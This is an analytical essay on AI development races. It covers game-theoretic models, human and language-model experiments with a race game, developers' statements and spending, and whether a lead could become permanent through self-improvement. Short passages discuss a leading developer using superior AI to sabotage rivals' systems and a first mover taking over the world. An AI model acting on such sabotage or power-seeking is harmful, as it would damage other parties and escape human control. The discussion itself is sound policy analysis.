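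Real publication would fall short of this. A company that delayed releasing its findings would have a head start in the meantime, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals would read whatever came out. The extreme case is still useful because it separates the number of competitors from the prize gap, which is how much a company loses if another one takes the prize. Two companies can proceed calmly if the second to arrive does almost as well as the first. A crowded market is evidence against a dangerous race only if it also shows that followers do well, because even ten companies can race recklessly for a prize that only one can keep.

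### Racing for a prize that is not worth the risk

Several of the models suggest that fear of catastrophe might not stop the race, however large the danger grew. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though, on average, achieving AGI would leave them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

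*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which rational competitors deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. Suppose the first company to deploy gains 100 if all goes well, the second gains nothing, and each deployment carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs both companies 1,000. A company that deploys first can expect to gain 90 from the prize and lose 100 from the possible catastrophe, for a total of −10. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −100. It therefore deploys, although both companies would be better off if neither did.

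Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change the decision. The expected loss is now 910 if the company deploys first and 1,000 if it waits, so it is still 90 better off deploying. The loss from the catastrophe is the same in either case, so it cancels out. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of cases in which companies race even though they expect a loss.

For this reason, Tan expects that "warning shots", meaning disasters that do not destroy humanity, will not slow the race. A warning shot might convince every company that the danger was greater than it had thought, but each would still prefer to be first. In the example, even if the chance of catastrophe rose from 10% to 50%, deploying first would still be worth 50 more than waiting.

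The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival might also hold back, and neither company gains or loses when both do, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. With the smaller catastrophe, waiting is better only if the company is more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back, while with the larger one, 9% is enough. A warning shot could therefore slow the race by changing what companies expect of each other.

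Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint can be stable once the danger of a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes companies or countries that have not yet started to race, whereas competitors already in a race assume that their rivals will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about what leaders believe their rivals will do. After a warning shot, customers and recruits might also abandon the company responsible, as they would in the reputation model, and governments might step in. Neither calculation includes these effects.

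Tan proposes two remedies, both of which change the payoffs. One makes a developer that causes a catastrophe liable for the harm to everyone. The other shares the prize, which reduces the reward for deploying first. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers because they cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be limited or cause extinction.

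### Can one company slow the others down?

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one company convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. This gives a reason for restraint to a company that doubts it would achieve anything by slowing down alone. A record of keeping promises even when they hurt its business might make a company's commitment believable. A safety reputation could then have some value in a race even if customers paid nothing for it.

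Gan finds a weaker effect. When one of three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the improvement from a rule for all three. Small acts of restraint may even make rivals speed up. When N companies are level, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each company keeps anyway. That multiple is three for three companies and eight for four.

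Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also has a limited effect. If every company had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

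The companies in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it, so they cannot reward or punish each other during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances on its own, and the danger depends on how far the more capable company has moved beyond it.

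One possible outcome in this model is pacing, in which companies deliberately slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A company that is behind always races. If the two are tied, both pause as long as they are not too far beyond the safe level. The threat that both will race later can give each a reason to hold back now, as in a repeated game, but with rivals rather than customers doing the punishing.

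In the same model, the companies may also never stop racing. According to Gan's summary, this can happen when risk is low but not when it is high, and pacing becomes harder if companies can hide their capabilities. In one version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance.

### How people and language models play the race

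*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2 or 2.4 for the round compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe development, depending on the rival's choice.

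The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they were level. Winning could bring a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faced no such risk.

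The experiment did not confirm its two main predictions. People chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitude to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers found other patterns only in later exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher after the rival made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on the statistical model.

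The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. As in Armstrong's model, the leader takes the whole prize, however small the lead. If both players are safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie and each ends with 59 points. If one player makes a single unsafe move while the other stays safe, the unsafe player wins by half a step. Even at the 90% maximum, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so this player can expect about 99 points.

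Winning was also worth 100 points, while nine safe rounds earned at most 9 and nine unsafe ones at most 21.6. The players were in much the same position as developers who expect one prize to outweigh their ordinary business. But the game had no customers, and Fernández Domingos and Han list reputational concerns among the features of real races that it leaves out. It therefore cannot show whether people would have been more careful if they had a valuable reputation to lose. The setbacks also harmed only the player who suffered them, whereas a real catastrophe would harm others too.

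Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds they chose unsafe development at very different rates:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
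| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

Models and people sometimes behaved differently even when their averages were similar. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. People also varied much more than the models. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play, they found all eleven among the human players but only a few in most of the models.

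Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the language models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither showed the steady rise that most of the formal models would predict as rivals join. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more rivals, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

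The language models may not have understood the game well. In a separate test, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to play as a highly risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

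## Do AI developers believe that the first to arrive takes most of the value?

Formal models treat the prize as a known number. A real company's decisions depend on how large its leaders think the prize is and how soon they expect someone to win it. AI company leaders have talked about both since 2015, and people who quote them often merge three beliefs: that one company will win, that one country will win, and that a company that falls behind can never catch up, even if no company's lead is ever secure.

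Only a developer that expects a single winning company weighs the full prize V against its reputational rent. An American developer that expects the United States to beat China has much less to gain from reaching AGI before another American company, but it has a reason to oppose any slowdown that Chinese developers don't share. A developer that fears falling behind hurries to stay in business, and may not expect a prize at all.

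### OpenAI's founders and the fear of a single winner

OpenAI's founders discussed this in emails that became public through a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, wrote to Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create one, but objected that Musk could do the same with the control he wanted over OpenAI.

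The founders evidently thought that one organisation might control AGI alone. Their messages are better evidence than a speech because they had no investors to impress, though Sutskever was bargaining with Musk and the threat of a dictator helped his argument. They also wrote more about power than profit. A leader who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster for the world has a reason to hurry even if winning would earn the company nothing. In Armstrong's model this is high enmity, where losing is almost as bad as a catastrophe.

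In December 2018, Musk, who had by then left the board, told the others in an email that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant compared with Google unless it could spend billions of dollars a year. He feared that OpenAI would fall behind, whether or not anyone won outright.

In its charter, published earlier that year, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

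An even chance over two years is about 29% a year. The earlier table showed that if the race had a 30% chance of ending each year and cutting corners raised the odds of winning by five percentage points, a prize of $85bn was enough to outweigh a $5bn rent. OpenAI had therefore promised to leave the race at about the point when a reputation would do least to restrain it. It gave a similar reason in the charter, where it worried that late development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise also assumes that the race has an end, because in a perpetual race no project would ever be about to finish. But the promise required no sacrifice in 2018, and OpenAI kept the right to judge which rivals deserved its help.

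The charter also contains a reason to hurry. OpenAI, then still a nonprofit with no product to sell, argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because policy and safety work alone would not be enough.

### The profit cap

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds. Returns above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

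Two months later, TechCrunch reported an interview in which Altman defended the arrangement. He said that if OpenAI built AGI, it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that. A light cone is the region of space and time that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach. The cap is better evidence than this remark, because Altman said "maybe" and was running a company that needed investors. OpenAI would not have written a hundredfold limit into contracts unless it thought returns might exceed it.

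OpenAI wrote in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI had thus accepted the central premise of the winner-take-all argument, that a large enough prize can tempt a developer into recklessness, and tried to make the prize smaller.

How well a profit cap could discourage cutting corners depends on how much money the company raises. If investors had put in $1bn, a hundredfold cap would have limited them to $100bn. In the main worked example, cutting corners was profitable only if the prize exceeded $456bn, so a company run purely for those investors would have stayed careful even if AGI were worth $10 trillion. If they had invested $10bn, the limit would have been $1 trillion, and cutting corners would again have been profitable. The cap also didn't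 limit the nonprofit's share or weaken the motives of leaders who wanted to be first for reasons other than money.

### Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2023

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the slides Anthropic was showing potential investors. Anthropic was raising money for a model it expected to need about 10^25 computing operations to train. It told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

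Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so it was predicting more than one winner. A developer sure of a place among the winners gains little by arriving a few weeks sooner, but for one that might narrowly miss out, those weeks could decide whether it gets a place at all. Anthropic was then a small company trying to get in, so its forecast gave it a strong reason to hurry.

Anthropic also had a reason to exaggerate. Investors who can wait usually do, and a warning that the opportunity will close in two years encourages them to invest now. But the slides show at least that Anthropic thought experienced investors would take the forecast seriously.

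### One winner or many? Statements from 2025

By 2025, leaders of AI companies were talking more often about competition between countries. In a January essay arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models. He conceded that this might not last, but said a temporary lead might turn into a "durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI. He did not predict which American company would benefit. The policy he argued for would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

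Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the idea that most of the market would have a single winner. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that one firm might win some consumer markets but that businesses want several suppliers, and that open-source models would act as a check on closed ones. This view suits Microsoft, which rents out computing power and profits when many interchangeable models run on it. In November Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own AI development, wrote that the company rejected talk of a race to AGI.

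OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, from December 2024, proposed ordinary shares so that the company could raise capital "with conventional terms like others in this space". In May 2025 Altman added another reason in a letter to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with "many great AGI companies". The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, and the nonprofit would keep control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that this took Altman only part of the way towards separating the company from the nonprofit.

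The letter is the clearest statement by any developer that it once took the possibility of a single winner seriously and had since changed its mind. But Altman wrote in the same letter that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, and investors who supply such sums don't like limits on their returns. The argument is also a little odd, because if many companies share the market, few investors will make 100 times their money, and a cap at that level costs them almost nothing. Removing the cap is worth most to investors who think OpenAI might still win outright. This inference isn't conclusive, because later investors faced lower caps, early ones could reach theirs through ordinary growth, and a complicated structure can put people off even if the cap never applies.

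Altman still wrote in terms of winning, ending the letter's list of aims with the hope that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI", a contest between political systems. In October 2025, after OpenAI completed its restructuring, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described what the new capital was for. According to the *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*, he said that access to computing power could decide whether "you are driving a lot of this technological change" or are "just one of the companies doing so". He assumed that several companies would survive and that leading would still be worth a great deal.

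Leaders elsewhere spoke mostly of the risk of being late. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI, but that building too slowly for superintelligence was the greater risk. Musk, who founded the rival developer xAI in 2023, said in June 2025 that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. His reasoning is close to Dziuda's explanation of why companies race even when they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

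By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped its 2018 promise to step aside for a safer rival project and help it (Euronews, 2026). That month Altman wrote on a personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. Altman had said a year earlier that there would be many AGI companies, but still thought that people in the industry were behaving as if one of them could dominate.

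### Anthropic's account of self-improvement

The belief in a single winner often rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each advance speeds up the next, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic called the point at which models can build their own successors "closing the loop", and thought it was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. A company could believe all of that and still not expect a single winner, if it thought its rivals would close the loop at about the same time.

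According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also supported a pause in development, provided that several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Both positions are weak evidence about whether Anthropic expects a single winner. If everyone slows down equally, each company's odds of winning stay the same, so even a company that firmly believes the winner will take most of the value can support a common slowdown. Slowing down alone would be better evidence that a company did not believe this.

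Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. This is Mowshowitz's own wording, from a list of takeaways, and the passages that others have quoted are more guarded. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, but as part of a warning that misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic also warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth "both within and between countries". Neither passage describes automated research as a way to beat its rivals.

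Even if Mowshowitz is right, the claim is about falling behind. A company might need to automate its research to avoid losing, but doing so would not guarantee a permanent win. An S-1 will tend to contain more about the threat from rivals than about what the company could gain by winning. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a danger from them, so its lawyers list every way it might lose. They have no similar reason to announce that it may come to dominate the world economy, and doing so would also interest competition regulators.

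Anthropic revised the filing twice in the next two weeks, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research in its safety policy. The threshold is two years' worth of normal progress in one year, where automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

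METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR thought that help from AI caused much of the increase.

Leaders who expect this kind of acceleration will probably raise their estimate of h, the chance that somebody reaches the prize in a given year, but not necessarily their estimate of V. If cutting corners improves a company's odds by one percentage point, a rise in h from 10% to 30% lowers the break-even prize in the earlier table from $2.3 trillion to $426bn. So a developer can become more willing to cut corners without coming to believe that the winner takes more.

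Anthropic withheld some of its evidence from METR's public report, including forecasts for future models, because it thought the information could speed up other developers. It evidently considers its lead worth protecting, but any company with trade secrets does too.

A few people's beliefs will have a lot of influence at Anthropic. The seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the cover of Anthropic's filing. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, but Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. New shareholders who doubt that the race has a winner will have little power to act on that doubt. Investors were still eager to buy. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, notes that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, above its initial range of $70 to $78.

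### Comparing words with spending

Some people take developers' enormous spending as proof that they expect an enormous prize. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4bn. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. OpenAI had already signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune.

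Fast growth makes these figures look less extreme. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's growth in that quarter at 45%, which he considered disappointing. If sales kept growing at that rate, Anthropic's revenue over the next two years would exceed the whole commitment. At 10% a quarter, revenue would take a little under five years to reach that total. Revenue has to pay for more than computing power, and growth of 45% a quarter cannot last long. But a company that expects strong demand can justify very large contracts without expecting to win the market outright. Altman also cited strong demand in his 2025 letter, since OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit their use.

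Much of the equipment would also keep its value if AGI came late or never. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta would use the extra computing power in its existing business, and at worst would build new infrastructure more slowly for a while. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a similar argument in July 2024, saying that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Both companies' spending resembles insurance against being late to AGI.

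The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing power for research and development and about $2bn to run its models for users. Heavy spending on research does not by itself show that a developer expects the first to arrive to take most of the value. Developers would also have to spend heavily on research in a perpetual race, because the best model one year may be ordinary the next.

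Urgent purchases of computing power are more suggestive. Anthropic bought $5bn of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's $974m operating profit into a $567m loss. A company willing to take such a loss puts a high value on having the capacity now. Anthropic may have wanted it to speed up research, or just to serve customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

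Other evidence counts against a belief in a single decisive prize. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because it is better to make money than to lose it. Someone who expected computing power to decide the future would choose the data centre. Anthropic was then spending much less than some of its rivals and expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. It has since made commitments on nearly the scale of OpenAI's, so either the preference was weaker than it sounded or demand overrode it. Yet Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised. A company convinced that the next few months would decide the outcome would presumably try to spend more of it, unless there was no more computing power to buy.

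Two choices would be hard to explain unless a developer believed that the first to reach AGI would take most of the value. It might keep its best models for its own research when it could sell them at a profit, or keep moving computing power from paying customers to research after the extra research had stopped improving the products it could sell. Companies rarely publish enough about how they divide their computing power for outsiders to tell whether they do either.

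### Why fear of falling behind may be enough

Since 2025, leaders of AI companies have talked more about falling behind than about a single company winning, and they have spent accordingly. Fear of falling behind can outweigh the value of a safety reputation even if developers don't expect the first to arrive to take most of the value.

Suppose that a developer at the frontier earns B a year from its ordinary business on top of its reputational rent R. Each year it has a probability f of falling behind for good, after which it earns nothing. Cutting corners lowers that probability by x. As before, the public finds out after one year and the rent disappears, but the ordinary business continues. The careful developer's future is worth

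(R + B) / (1 − δ(1 − f))

and the future of the one that cuts corners is worth

R + (B + c) / (1 − δ(1 − f + x))

This example uses the usual rent of $5bn, saving of $2bn and discount factor of 0.9, with a 10% chance each year of falling behind. If cutting corners halves that chance, it pays when the ordinary business earns more than about $4.6bn a year. If cutting corners lowers the chance only to 9%, the ordinary business has to earn about $39bn a year.

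In this calculation, a successful business makes a developer less careful because the developer has more to lose by falling behind. Like Δ, x can be negative if a loss of trust drives away researchers or customers, which gives the developer another reason to be careful. The calculation also assumes that a developer that loses the lead never regains it. If it can catch up within a year, it loses a year's profit at the frontier but keeps its later profits, so the fear of falling behind gives it much less reason to cut corners.

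## Could the first developer to arrive keep its lead?

People who fear falling behind for good or hope to win outright both assume that one developer's lead can become permanent. In most industries, a lead of a few months doesn't last. People who expect a winner-take-all race think recursive self-improvement could make AI an exception.

### Why a small lead might grow

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability that AI itself drives, by writing better AI software, designing better chips or building more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company, because a company could improve its software on the chips it already had, without waiting for anyone else. An explosion that also involved designing and making chips would need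 factories and suppliers in many places, so they expect it to spread power more widely.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how fast progress could become once AI has automated AI research. The model starts with a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times and gives a 60% chance that progress then keeps accelerating. It assumes that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. The first three columns below give the results, and the last shows how much earlier-pace progress a three-month lead would represent at the average speed in each case:

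| Progress at the earlier pace | Time it takes | Chance | A three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | A year or less | About 60% | At least 9 months |
| 10 years or more | A year or less | About 20% | At least 30 months |
| 3 years or more | Four months or less | About 40% | At least 27 months |
| 10 years or more | Four months or less | About 10% | At least 90 months |

One reader objected that the formal presentation would lead people to mistake such crude estimates for evidence about the future. That seems fair, because the percentages follow from broad guesses. The model is more useful for showing how a fast takeoff would enlarge a lead than for judging how likely such a takeoff is.

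In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how the leader might keep its lead permanently. It could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate the world, and he argues that a faster takeoff makes this more likely. If the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some writers think the first state or private group to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

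### Three months at ten times the pace

Suppose that one developer is three months ahead of another, and that both speed up tenfold when their AI reaches the same milestone. The table measures each developer's progress beyond that milestone in months of work at the old pace:

| Months since the leader reached the milestone | Leader | Follower | Gap in capability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
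| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 months |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3 months |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3 months |
| 12 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 3 months |

The gap in capability grows tenfold, to two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the follower might lose most of its customers. But the follower still reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. This holds even if progress keeps accelerating, provided that each developer's speed depends only on how advanced its own AI is, because the follower then repeats the leader's path three months later. If progress stops at some limit, the follower catches up three months after the leader reaches it.

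The gap in time grows only if something keeps the follower slower than the leader. For example, if the follower speeds up fivefold instead of tenfold, it doesn't reach the leader's month-12 level until month 27. It is then 15 months behind, and it falls another month behind every two months.

A shortage of computing power could let the first developer keep its lead. AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments, so a company with half as many chips can run about half as much research. A leader that started with more computing power, or used its lead to get more, could pull steadily further ahead.

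### What a leader could do with the time

If the follower has equal resources, the leader has three months to make its advantage permanent. It could use its superior AI to sabotage rivals' systems or to win rules that keep them out of the market. It could sign customers to long contracts and build its AI so deeply into their work that changing supplier would be difficult. It could also outbid rivals for computing power, or become so useful to a government that officials protected its position.

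Most of these steps depend on people and physical things that would not speed up with AI research. In three months, a leader might make thirty months of AI progress, but construction, contract negotiation and legislation would advance at their usual pace. The leader could outbid others for existing data centres, but could not build many new ones in that time. Sabotage would be quicker because it needs only software, though it would be a crime and might provoke retaliation.

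Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar point about competition between countries. Someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers before a better model can produce better drones. Bauschard therefore thinks that anyone who predicts a decisive lead should say which capability the lead is in, whether it is large enough to defeat countermeasures, and whether it would outlast the next model release. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. But a company would need far less than military supremacy to dominate its market, so his argument does not rule out a commercial winner.

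Rivals might also act before the interval ended. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. A large lead can thus make rivals more dangerous, because they have less to lose by acting and little time left to act.

A leader can also use its lead for safety work. Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much time as American companies are ahead of Chinese projects. The same limit applies to a company that slows down alone. If it uses a three-month lead for extra testing, its rivals catch up and it loses the time it could have used to entrench itself. A developer that thinks the lead could decide everything will see such a delay as a great loss.

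### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

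At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead equals a little under six months of earlier progress. The confidence interval gives a range of four and a half to about eight and a half months. A lead of that size could win many customers, but it is much shorter than the thirty months in the example.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests were analysed, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that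 the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

The doubling in progress may conceal a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that AI must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The estimate has three steps:

- Capability depends on computing power as well as better algorithms. To double overall progress without any extra computing power, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
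- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
- The easiest discoveries come first, so after several months of faster progress researchers need a still larger boost just to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speedup of about twelve times. But the lead-time example depends on AI progress being ten times as fast, and researchers who work ten times as fast have not achieved that. Cotra worries that the effect could compound, as better AI speeds up the researchers further. A simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year.

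Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Tadepalli looks at computing power for research, including experiments. A company has good reason to buy more of this when its researchers become more productive, and accounting for the growth in research computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, while doubling both labour and computing power would be enough. If Tadepalli is right, AI labour is less likely to produce a runaway lead by itself, and access to computing power matters more.

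A third explanation is that Anthropic made an improvement its competitors had already made. In a response to METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but at different times. OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anthropic sped up in late 2025, and because it had previously been improving slightly faster than OpenAI, it caught up and moved ahead.

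On this account, OpenAI reached a milestone about a year early, sped up sharply and still lost its lead. It is unclear from this history whether the same would happen with automated research, which could accelerate repeatedly, whereas the reasoning models brought a single jump. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make a continuing acceleration easier to see, since including the latest one raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company's true lead may therefore be larger than its public products suggest.

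Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. This does not imply a much larger lead, since three months of research at double the old pace produce what six months did before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

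Anthropic's policy also sets a second threshold, a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Reaching this threshold would be stronger evidence of a potential runaway lead, because human staff would no longer limit the pace of research. In a document published the day before the announcement, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to the threshold.

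### How rivals could catch up

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than additional computing power had. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than ten times the computation of the training run it had described to investors in 2023.

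A lead based on algorithms is easier to lose than one based on data centres, because a rival can learn an idea without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. But Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a rival with little of it may struggle to find the next idea.

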